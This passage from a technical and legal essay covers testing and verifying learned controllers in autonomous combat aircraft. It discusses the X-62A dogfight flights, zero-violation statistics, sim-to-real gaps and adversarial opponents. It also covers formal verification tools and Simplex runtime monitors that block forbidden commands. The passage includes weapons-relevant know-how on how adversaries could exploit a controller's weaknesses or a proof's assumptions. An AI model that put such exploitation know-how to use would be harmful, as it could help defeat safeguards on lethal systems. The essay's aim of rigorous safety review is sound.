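Others compare the machine with a person. International Weapons Review, a consultancy, argued in 2017 that a machine must at least equal a trained human operator and should do better where possible. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2009 that autonomous weapons might follow the law more consistently than soldiers do. If he is right, matching a human is too low a standard. Farrant and Ford wrote in 2017 that the required reliability should depend on how a failure would affect the system's ability to comply with the rule in question. Persi Paoli and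 colleagues ask, for every scenario, whether the autonomous weapon would obey the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same effect, but they don't say that it must.

The ICRC is stricter. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to restrict the use of others to situations without civilians. A good average score would not satisfy either condition.

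The ICRC's concern about averages is reasonable. Suppose human crews wrongly attack 3 vehicles in 100 doubtful cases and a controller wrongly attacks 2. The controller is better on average, but its errors may all be ambulances in fog, while the crews' errors may be scattered. On a foggy day near a hospital, every aircraft with that software would make the same mistake. KataGo lost to a weak but unusual opponent because of this kind of flaw. Equality with a trained human is therefore a sensible minimum only if it is required in each type of situation that matters legally, not just overall.

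### Tactics that no human could perform

In another hypothetical, a drone shoots a tenth of a second after an armed person appears in a doorway. No soldier can react that fast, so the reviewer can't compare the drone with a trained human. The reviewer can still make UNIDIR's comparison with another weapon used for the same effect, such as a guided missile fired at the building. The law of armed conflict doesn't limit weapons to human speed, and the rules on targets and civilians apply unchanged.

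Speed affects the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Waiting another second in a doorway can get a soldier killed, but with a drone the military may risk only equipment. Suppose tests show that waiting an extra second halves the number of people wrongly identified but leads to the loss of two more drones in every hundred fights. A state could argue that the drones' military value affects what is feasible, but the argument would be weak if the state had plenty of drones. The duty of precaution may therefore require a machine to wait longer than a person.

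No supervisor can call off a mistaken attack within a tenth of a second, so the software must be able to. However, the law does not generally require an attacker to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before the first shot, so a tactic is not unlawful merely because it leaves no time to do so.

Humans also cannot perceive some tactics. White and colleagues describe a signal that sounds like random noise but that the enemy's software classifies as a medical convoy. If a vehicle learned to transmit this signal and then attacked, the legal question would be the same as for a false medical code, but a lawyer watching the recording would see no false emblem and hear nothing odd. Testers therefore need to record how the simulated enemy's software classified each vehicle when the enemy held its fire.

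## What simulation runs and test flights can show about rule-breaking

A lawyer deciding whether a commander could foresee a breach, or whether a restriction is strict enough, needs to know how often the controller breaks the rule. Developers estimate this violation rate by running the controller many times in a simulator and, if they can, by flying it. The best-known flight record comes from the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School operates. Learned controllers flew it in mock dogfights, and officials reported no breach of the training rules that Heron's program had ignored in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

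### The X-62A flights

The Trials were an early part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which began in 2019. DARPA skipped the planned next phase with smaller aircraft, saving a year or more, according to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In December 2022 four developers (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL) flew their programs on the X-62A against simulated opponents. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems the year before. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights that month, including its own tests of longer-range combat.

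Two pilots sat in the cockpit and could disconnect the software. An older system of "safety trips" also monitors more than 200 limits and hands control to a safety pilot when the aircraft approaches one. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that the team did not change this system for the AI flights. He said every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

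Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the flights progressed gradually from defensive manoeuvres to attacks and then to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the software during the dogfights. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reported that officials withheld the win-loss record for national security reasons.

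The statement that "there were no violations of the training rules" comes from a DARPA video. The Debrief attributes it to Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant.

### Training and testing for the rules

The Defense Department said that the team worked "in advance of formal verification methods", meaning before anyone could prove mathematically that such software obeys a rule. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, the team trained and tested the programs on two groups of requirements. The safety requirements covered the aircraft's flight limits and collisions with the ground or other aircraft. The requirements that the department called "ethical" covered combat training rules, weapons engagement zones (the airspace in which a weapon may be used) and clear avenues of fire (nobody else in the line of fire).

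Johns Hopkins APL wrote the software that connects every developer's program to the aircraft. APL says this software included simulated weapons and the training rules, so the team could monitor the rules in software before a flight. Each Shield AI program had to pass tests in simulation and then on real aircraft hardware before it flew. The company expected each program to destroy the opponent in more than 90% of the fights it began with an advantage, and to be shot down in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive.

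Engineers added some limits only after noticing they were missing. The early simulations had nothing to stop a program from overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, and the team added structural limits before the live flights. After the first flights, pilots complained that Shield AI's program closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested limiting closing speed according to range, and the engineers built that limit into the training.

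Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* says the company aimed for "near-zero safety violations". It also lists coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft as one of the conditions for stopping a fight. A crew following this condition would normally have ended a fight before the controller could break the 500-foot minimum. The closest distance officials reported was 2,000 feet. The flights are good evidence that the controllers, their added limits and the crews together kept the aircraft well apart, but they provide very little evidence of what a controller would do at 600 feet with nobody ready to stop it.

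### From 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A during a mock dogfight with a crewed F-16. At the time, there was no civil or military procedure for certifying learned software for flight-critical use, Valpiani said in a video covered in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

In Have Remy, a 2025 project, learned controllers flew an aircraft to evade simulated missiles. Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin chose at least five controllers from dozens and flew them about six times. The crew took over when the aircraft evaded the missile, was hit, or exceeded the safety limits. To go left, one controller banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. First Lieutenant James Wang told Aerospace America that his test flight was "extremely nauseating".

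In April 2026 the X-62A intercepted a live T-38 jet using infrared sensor data. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. A parallel project tested stronger safety rules that keep the software within limits set by its users. By July a learned controller was also flying an ordinary F-16, fitted with a conversion kit, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. DARPA (2026) plans to use a small fleet of these jets for Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, its next programme, on groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing that programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about the trustworthiness of combat AI.

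More X-62A flights are planned. The Air Force wanted three research proposals for fiscal years 2027 and 2028 and received more than 30, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller breaks a rule with probability p in each engagement, and engagements are independent. The probability of n engagements without a violation is

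(1 − p)^n

If p is large, a long clean record is unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If each of the 21 flights counts as one trial, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 13.3% on the rate of rule-breaking, at 95% confidence. A controller that broke the rules on one flight in eight would still have had about a 6% chance of a clean record. The true rate may be far lower than 13%, but 21 clean trials are too few to exclude rates up to that level.

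Testers need about 30,000 runs without a violation to show that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) gives the required number as −ln(α)/p, where p is the rate to be ruled out and α is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05. It puts the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at no more than about one per 250 million kilometres. Showing that a self-driving car does better would take about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident.

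If testers see one violation, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, so they need around 47,000 runs to support the same claim of 1 in 10,000.

### Why 21 flights are not 21 trials

The formula assumes that the same controller faced every trial. On the X-62A, engineers reprogrammed the controllers almost daily, and crews could switch between versions in the air. The flights also involved several developers. But each flight could contain several engagements, which would make 21 too low a count. The table shows how much the bound depends on these choices, using an invented figure of ten engagements per flight.

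| Way of counting the clean record | Independent trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One controller, one trial per flight | 21 | 13% |
| Four developers' controllers, about five flights each | 5 for each controller | 45% |
| A materially different version on every flight | 1 for each version | 95% |
| One controller, ten independent engagements per flight | 210 | 1.4% |
| One controller, ten related engagements per flight | about 38 | 7.5% |

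The last row adjusts for the weather, crew and opponent that engagements on the same flight share. If m is the number of engagements per flight and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, n engagements are equivalent to roughly n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. The table uses ρ = 0.5.

Some software changes were probably irrelevant to the training rules, so the 95% row is too harsh. Only a comparison of the old and new versions can show which changes were irrelevant.

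Changing the software after each test also creates a selection problem. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers systems that developers have adjusted to pass a test with no failures. A controller with a violation rate of 10% has an 11% chance of completing 21 trials without a violation. If a developer tests ten such controllers, there is a 69% chance that at least one will pass and can be submitted. Testers should therefore set the software version and the number of trials beforehand, and report every attempt.

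Finally, each test case must be as likely in testing as in real operation, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calls matching the "operational profile". The X-62A team sensibly started with the easier manoeuvres instead, kept every test low-risk, and flew against colleagues who were themselves supposed to follow the training rules. Even 30,000 such flights would provide little evidence of how the system would behave in a war.

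### Using what is already known

Testers often have other evidence, such as earlier simulations, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine it with a test record that shows no violations. However, the conclusion can then depend mostly on a confident assumption. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) limits this risk for self-driving cars with a method that requires only a few beliefs from assessors and calculates with the least favourable assumptions that fit them.

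Applied to violations, suppose an assessor is already 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants to be 95% sure that it is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The least favourable case puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000. After n clean runs, the assessor's confidence is

0.9(1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.9(1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.1(1 − 0.0001)^n]

An assessor who starts out 90% sure reaches 95% after about 8,300 runs instead of 30,000, but one who starts out only 50% sure needs about 33,000. The reduction comes entirely from the earlier evidence, so a reviewer should ask where the 90% came from.

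### Importance sampling

Thirty thousand simulated fights are affordable, but many violations are much rarer than 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making rare situations common in the test and then correcting for having done so. If f(x) is the probability of situation x in real operation and g(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated violation rate is

(1/n) Σ v(x_i) · f(x_i)/g(x_i)

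where v is 1 for a run with a violation and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an airliner strays into one fight in 10,000, and the controller fires dangerously close to it in a fifth of those fights. The true rate is 1 in 50,000, so 100,000 ordinary simulations would produce about two violations. If testers put an airliner into half the fights, 1,000 simulations produce about 100 violations. To correct for the added airliners, testers count each violation as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of one, which gives an estimated rate of 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 50,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 5.6 million runs to estimate the rate as precisely.

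The method depends on knowing how common the rare situation is. If the estimate assumes that airliners stray into one fight in 10,000 but the true rate is one in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. Civilian traffic records may supply this number in peacetime, but nobody has good figures for a future war.

The method also depends on testers having picked the right situation. In the example, each fight without an airliner counts about double, so a single violation among those 500 fights would add 0.002 to the estimate, a hundred times as much as all the airliner cases together. Even if there is no such violation, the rate in fights without airliners could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three. Testers therefore also need a large ordinary sample to cover violations whose cause they did not guess.

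Testers can use results from adaptive stress testing and trained opponents to choose g, but they then have to draw a new sample with known probabilities.

### The gap between simulator and aircraft

A rule-breaking rate measured in a simulator may not hold in real flight. To measure the difference, testers fly a situation, recreate it in simulation, and compare the two records. The X-62A team found differences between simulation and flight on its first flights. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the students in Have Remy also evaluated software that monitors how closely a controller's real flying matches its simulated performance.

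The size of the gap between simulation and real flight depends on what testers measure. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) tested a neural network that commands a drone's motors directly. Position and velocity mostly matched the simulation, but the motor commands differed more. The researchers blamed inaccurate estimates of how quickly the motors respond, which they could correct by measuring a motor on a test bench. For the 500-foot rule, testers should compare the closest distance in simulated and real fights. If real passes come up to 150 feet closer than simulated ones, a simulated pass at 620 feet should not count as compliant.

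A real violation rate can be no higher than

p_sim + d

where p_sim is the rate in the simulator and d is the share of engagements in which the aircraft would break the rule but the simulator shows it complying. Testers can run a million clean simulations and make p_sim tiny, but they need real flights to estimate d. After 21 matched flights without a disagreement, the bound on d is still 13%. To claim less, they have to argue from the margin. If simulated passes never come closer than 1,100 feet and the simulator has never been wrong by more than 150, a breach would require an error four times larger than any seen so far. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but the rule of three doesn't supply it.

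Developers try to make controllers tolerate differences between simulation and real flight by varying the simulator during training. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) varied its flight model by up to 30% and attributes the controller's robustness to model errors to this variation. On real flights, however, the controller became unpredictable because of a problem that varying the flight model could not have revealed. One of the controller's inputs was the time since the engagement began. The software ran continuously while an operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so this input soon exceeded any value from training.

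The same interceptor surprised its developers by swinging its nose from side to side in level flight, both in simulation and in the air. Seeing the behaviour in both shows that it transfers from simulator to aircraft, but doesn't show that anyone understands it.

Sensors are a larger gap for combat aircraft. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, points out that the controller in the ACE flights received the opponent's state as data. He lists problems that real sensors add, including false alarms from radar warning receivers and infrared cameras that lose a target against the sky. A controller that receives everyone's position can keep a perfectly clear avenue of fire. The infrared intercepts of April 2026 removed some of this help, but they involved one cooperative target.

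Engineers can use flight data to correct the simulator. They adjust its parameters until it reproduces the recorded flights, then retrain the controller in the corrected version. AFRL's team could fly a controller, update it from the data and fly it again within hours. But a simulator fitted to 21 flights will match those flights, so testers need to hold back some recordings and check the simulator against them.

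### Opponents who adapt

All these calculations assume that conditions stay the same. The weather doesn't depend on how well a controller handles fog, but an enemy who notices that it handles fog badly will wait for fog.

Suppose a controller always breaks a rule when an opponent approaches in one unusual way, and the opponents in the test do this once in 20,000 fights. The testers have a 22% chance of seeing no violation in 30,000 runs, in which case they would report a rate below 1 in 10,000. An enemy who discovers the approach can use it in every fight, as the adversaries did with KataGo's weakness, and the violation rate then rises to 100% with no change to the software.

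More runs against the same opponents won't show how often a different opponent could cause violations. Testers can instead train opponents to provoke violations and report the highest rate that any of them achieves. That figure is a lower bound on the rate an enemy could cause, since a cleverer opponent might achieve more. The rule of three gives an upper bound, so the two numbers should not be averaged.

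The X-62A flights provide almost no evidence about rule-breaking. Search wrote in 2025 that the aircraft had not yet faced non-cooperative adversaries or a contested environment.

### Stating the result

Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a drug is safe, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A report on a learned controller should answer similar questions for each rule. An invented example:

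Version 12 of the controller flew 40 engagements against crewed F-16s on 40 days, with no changes to the controller during that time. Tracking ten times a second never showed the aircraft less than 500 feet apart. Safety pilots stopped three engagements when the aircraft were 1,000 feet apart. If none of those three would have become a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 7%. If all three would have, it is 18%. The same version had no violations in 30,000 simulated engagements, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 in the simulator, but real passes came up to 150 feet closer than simulated ones. The human opponents followed training rules. In simulation, one of five opponents trained to provoke a violation succeeded in 12% of fights.

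Reporting only "no violations in 30,040 engagements" leaves out most of what matters here. The stopped engagements are especially easy to overlook because nobody broke a rule in them.

If the report covers many rules, the bounds need adjusting. With 20 rules, each at 95% confidence, there is a fair chance that at least one bound is wrong. To be 95% confident in all 20 together, testers can divide the accepted 5% chance of error by 20, which raises each bound from 3/n to about 6/n. Showing that every rate is below 1 in 10,000 then takes about 60,000 clean runs.

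## Mathematical proofs about learned controllers

A proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that no tester thought of, while tests can't rule out a violation that none of the test opponents provoked. If engineers prove that a controller holds its fire for every combination of speeds, angles and distances in that range, an enemy can't find a combination within it that makes the controller fire.

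To get such a proof, engineers have to write both the range and the rule as formulas. Proofs that rely on logic solvers also require complete access to the network's structure and weights, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). An air force whose supplier treats the weights as a trade secret can test the controller but can't prove anything about it this way.

### A network with two neurons

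Most verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, handle networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a sum x, then outputs max(0, x), which is x if x is positive and zero otherwise.

Take a network with one input, two ReLU units and one output. The input x is the opponent's bearing, from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), and the output y is how hard the aircraft turns:

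a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

Suppose y must never exceed 1.5. Testers could try a thousand values of x without finding a violation, but infinitely many values in between would remain untested.

Interval arithmetic computes bounds on the network's output for the whole input range at once. If x lies between −1 and 1, then a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the rule, because it allows a and b to both equal 1, which would require the opponent to be far left and far right at once.

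Splitting the problem into cases tightens the bound. If x is zero or more, b is 0 and a is at most 1. If x is negative, a is 0 and b is at most 1. Either way, y is at most 1, so the rule holds. If the limit had been 0.9, the search would have found a counterexample, x = 1, which engineers could replay in the simulator.

Each unit can be on or off, so a network with n units has up to 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. Current tools therefore try tighter bounds before splitting into cases. When x is between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds these two bounds, x cancels out, which shows that y is at most 1 without any splitting.

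### ACAS Xu and the verifiers since

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The system used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, and its developers were exploring whether 45 small networks, needing less than three megabytes, could replace it. Each network has five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and 300 ReLU units, which was a lot to verify in 2017. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to rule out faults in the networks.

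The Reluplex verifier searches for an input that breaks the rule. It treats the network as a set of linear equations, temporarily lets some ReLU units take inconsistent values, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. It often split only about a tenth of the units before the bounds determined whether the rest were on or off.

Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never give "clear of conflict" as their advice in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Proving a rule about distant, slower intruders took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. Another rule said that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice for such an intruder, and 35 networks broke it. Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards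 repeating their previous advice. The rule was at fault, and reviewers should expect some first drafts of formal rules of engagement to have similar faults.

Verifiers now solve the ACAS Xu problems easily. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare 13 tools. Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of these problems. Researchers had an AI coding agent write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months.

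The winner settled 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. *Bounding the Black Box* puts the limit for solver-based proofs at a few thousand neurons, but the winner, which relies mainly on straight-line bounds, also settled all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Those questions concerned pixel-level changes to a given photograph, while a rule of engagement has to hold across a much wider range, covering every position and speed in a combat zone.

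Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about one type of image network, while the winner proved only 123 of them. ACT's extra proofs are hard to trust because it had ten answers marked incorrect elsewhere. However, the organisers can reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A reviewer should therefore ask for the same result from two independently written tools.

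Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while an aircraft's processor rounds numbers. Rounding changed the outcome of some of Lockheed Martin's simulated dogfights, so a proof that holds by a tiny margin may not hold on the aircraft.

### From one decision to a whole flight

The ACAS Xu proofs each concern a single decision. A separation rule depends on many decisions in a row, each of which moves the aircraft and so changes the next input. Reachability analysis follows a whole set of situations forward in time. Let R₀ be the set of starting states, where a state lists positions, speeds and angles. Let π be the policy, let f give the next state, and let w stand for anything the policy doesn't control, such as wind or another pilot, within a permitted set W. The states that the system can reach one step later are

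R_(k+1) = { f(x, π(x), w) : x in R_k, w in W }

The condition to prove is that none of these sets, up to the last step, contains an unsafe state.

Software usually can't compute the sets exactly, so it computes slightly larger ones. If the larger sets contain no unsafe state, neither do the real ones. If the larger sets do contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the unsafe state may lie in the part the software added. The excess tends to grow, since each enlarged set is the starting point for computing the next.

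In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compare four such tools on 12 control problems. No controller has more than about a thousand neurons, and the largest systems have 12 state variables. In one problem, a quadrotor has to climb to a set height and stay there during a five-second run in which its controller makes 50 decisions. One tool proved that the controller does this in 33 seconds. Another took 58 minutes and had to divide the starting states into 1,024 pieces, and a third tool succeeded only when the range of starting states was a hundredth as wide.

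No tool could prove that a docking spacecraft keeps to its speed limit for 40 seconds, although simulations suggested that it does. This was one of 12 problems that the organisers had also set in 2025, and the list of solved ones hardly changed. The spacecraft's controller was trained by reinforcement learning and has only 512 neurons in its hidden layers. Each of Lockheed Martin's dogfighting policies had 12,288 neurons, and the program issued 3,000 commands a minute.

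### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate makes it unnecessary to follow the system step by step. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0 now, then B is still at most 0 at the next step, for every w in W.

A system that starts at or below zero then stays there, so it never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs.

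Suppose a drone flies at speed v towards a hovering aircraft at distance d, and can slow down at a rate a. It needs v²/(2a) to stop, so a natural choice is

B = 500 + v²/(2a) − d

At 100 feet a second, braking at 20 feet per second squared, the drone needs 250 feet to stop, so B reaches zero 750 feet from the other aircraft. If engineers ignore the delay between decisions, they have to prove that the network brakes fully in every state where B is zero. If the other aircraft starts moving towards the drone at speed w, B rises at rate w even under full braking, so the certificate fails.

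Finding a suitable B is difficult for more complicated systems. Researchers often train a second network as B and then use a verifier to check the conditions. In VNN-COMP 2026, three tools settled all 12 questions about certificates of this kind, proving six and finding counterexamples to six. The systems had two to six state variables. The simple airplane model in ARCH-COMP has 12 state variables, so two such aircraft have 24, or 21 if only their relative position matters.

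### Proving the 500-foot rule

For the 500-foot rule, engineers would have to prove that the aircraft stay at least 500 feet apart up to some time T, for every starting state in R₀, every permitted manoeuvre by the other pilot, and every permitted sensor error. Sogokon and colleagues describe a proposal to write assumptions about the environment into the specification as part of a contract. Here the contract would need at least three assumptions, covering the starting state, the other pilot's manoeuvres, and the sensor error.

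The proof assumes that the aircraft moves as its model does, and Webster and colleagues' model was off by 309 feet. The result can also depend on how the controller's timing is represented. In ARCH-COMP, three tools treated a learned controller as acting 20 times a second and proved that it brings a pendulum into the required range in time. The fourth tool treated the same controller as acting continuously and found a violation.

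The proof also assumes a limit on sensor error. If measured positions can be wrong by up to 50 feet, the proof has to cover every reading within 50 feet of each true position. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) address this kind of problem in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. A larger error widens the sets the proof has to cover and makes the proof harder. A proof that assumes a 50-foot limit doesn't cover a sensor that loses the other aircraft altogether.

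Assumptions about people matter just as much. In one ARCH-COMP problem, a learned system advises a pilot who is descending towards another aircraft about 130 feet below. The other aircraft flies straight, and the pilot has to stay more than 100 feet above or below it for ten seconds. For a descent of 22.5 feet a second, two tools proved that the pilot would follow this rule if they always picked the middle of the permitted responses, but found a violation if the pilot always picked the least helpful one. At 25.5 feet a second, the pilot broke the rule under both assumptions.

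If the other pilot may do anything a fighter can physically do, the 500-foot statement is false, so no verifier can prove it. The statement can be true only if the set W excludes deliberate attempts to get closer, which is a reasonable assumption in training but not for a rule that has to hold in combat.

Engineers can also prove a weaker property that depends only on the controller, for example that it always turns away from an aircraft that is ahead, closing, and within 3,000 feet. Like the ACAS Xu properties, this one concerns a single decision. A proof wouldn't guarantee 500 feet of separation, but it would rule out the controller steering into a close pass from that position.

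### Limits

No formula picks out the images that contain a civilian, so a verifier can't prove that a classifier recognizes civilians. It can prove that the classifier's label for a given photograph stays the same if each pixel's brightness changes by up to 1/255 of the full range. The proof doesn't show that the label is correct, and it doesn't cover a photograph of the same person in the rain. In VNN-COMP, the tools proved that many labels were stable for two networks that classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For three classifiers of German road signs, the tools found counterexamples to 36 of 45 claims that a label was stable, and proved none.

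An enemy can also violate the proof's assumptions, and anyone who obtains the list of assumptions can use it to choose what to try. For example, a proof that allows for 50 feet of sensor error no longer applies if the enemy makes the radar show an aircraft 2,000 feet from its true position.

The computation required grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each of 21 inputs into ten parts gives 10^21 pieces to check. Developers can reduce the computation by training networks that are easier to verify. In ARCH-COMP, one tool took 412 seconds to verify a robot controller trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states. But this kind of training can reduce performance. In VNN-COMP, an image classifier trained this way to tolerate changes of 2/255 was right about 84% of the time, and one trained to tolerate changes of 8/255 was right only 57%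 of the time.

A proof no longer applies once the weights change, so developers have to repeat it after every retraining, even if the tactics look the same. Repeating it may take little effort once the formulas exist. VNN-COMP's new file format also allows queries about several networks at once. A reviewer could check whether the old and new versions ever make different firing decisions within a stated range of inputs, which would help decide whether the new version needs another legal review.

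### Copying a policy into a readable form

Engineers can also replace the network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the target closer than 9,000 feet?" They run the network in a simulator, record what it does in each situation, and fit a tree to the records. They then let the tree control the vehicle, check what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches, and fit the tree again. Without this repetition, a small error can take the tree into situations the records don't cover.

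Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published a method of this kind, VIPER, in 2018. It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong move has serious consequences. Its decision trees performed as well as the original networks at a version of the video game Pong, at a simpler game based on Pong, and at balancing a pole on a cart. Bastani and his colleagues also proved that the tree for the simpler game never loses. In the same year, Abhinav Verma and colleagues searched for short programs to imitate a network that drove a simulated racing car. The programs were slower than the network, but they drove more smoothly and coped better with unfamiliar tracks.

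These tasks are much simpler than a dogfight, so a tree that copied a fighter's policy would probably lose some performance. It could also miss rare behaviour. At 50 decisions a second, a tree that agrees with the network on 99.9% of decisions still differs from it once every 20 seconds on average. A proof about the tree doesn't apply to the network, so the armed force has to install the tree in place of the network.

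A decision tree with 10,000 branches is too long for anyone to usefully read from top to bottom, but software can check it easily because each branch is a short list of inequalities. A reviewer who finds an unacceptable branch can have it changed.

### Rules of engagement within reach

Engineers can prove that a controller complies with a rule only if someone has translated the rule into formulas. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues wrote in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (2020) that nobody could yet automate this translation for written standards. The table gives a rough judgement for several rules, based on the results from 2026.

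| Rule | What engineers would prove | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| No head-on gun attacks within 9,000 feet in training | The firing output stays off for every angle and distance the rule covers | Good for a small network with numerical inputs |
| Stay inside the assigned zone and above the minimum altitude | A barrier certificate, or reachability over a few seconds | Good for simplified aircraft with few state variables |
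| Keep 500 feet from an aircraft whose pilot also follows the rule | Reachability, with limits on the other pilot's manoeuvres | Possible for short, simplified encounters |
| Keep 500 feet from an aircraft that is trying to get closer | The same, with no limits on the other pilot | None, because the statement is generally false |
| Hold fire if the sensors detect civilians within a set radius | The firing output stays off whenever the count is above zero | Good, but covers only the civilians detected |
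| Hold fire if civilians are present, or if the enemy is surrendering | No adequate formula exists | Out of reach |

Engineers can enforce rules about firing by masking the network's firing command with a few lines of ordinary code. That code is far easier to prove correct than the network, so they may not need a proof about the network. Such proofs are more useful for rules about movement.

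## Blocking forbidden actions during operation

A proof about a neural network no longer holds once developers retrain the network. Engineers can avoid repeating much of the proof work by putting a runtime monitor between the network and the vehicle's controls. The monitor is separate software that observes the system during operation and blocks or replaces commands that would break a rule. A proof about the monitor still holds after retraining because it assumes nothing about what the network will command.

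### The Simplex architecture

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers on dangerous equipment. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. At each step, the vehicle receives

- the learned controller's command, if the state it leads to lies in a safe set S
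- the backup's command otherwise

S contains the states from which the backup can keep obeying the rule from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes S from the larger set of states that currently obey the rule. Its example is a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash.

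*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup doesn't have to do the learned controller's job. A fighter's backup might only turn away and circle in empty airspace. But a weaker backup can rescue the aircraft from fewer situations, so S shrinks and the monitor has to intervene more often. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

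They can compute S in advance, or have the monitor simulate the backup's path during the flight. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, also check the backup's commands during operation, so nobody has to prove beforehand that the backup is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

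Designers also have to decide when to return control to the learned controller. If the monitor returns it immediately, the aircraft may switch between the two controllers several times a second. In the traditional design the backup keeps control permanently, so an enemy could disable the learned controller by triggering the monitor once. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that returns control and also retrains the network during operation. An armed force that copied the retraining would have a weapon that learns in service, which would cause problems for legal review.

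### The 500-foot rule needs 3,700 feet

Suppose two jets on a training flight approach head-on at 1,600 feet a second, and the backup manoeuvre needs two seconds to stop them closing. They may cover another 3,200 feet in that time, so the monitor has to act at

500 + 1,600 × 2 = 3,700 feet

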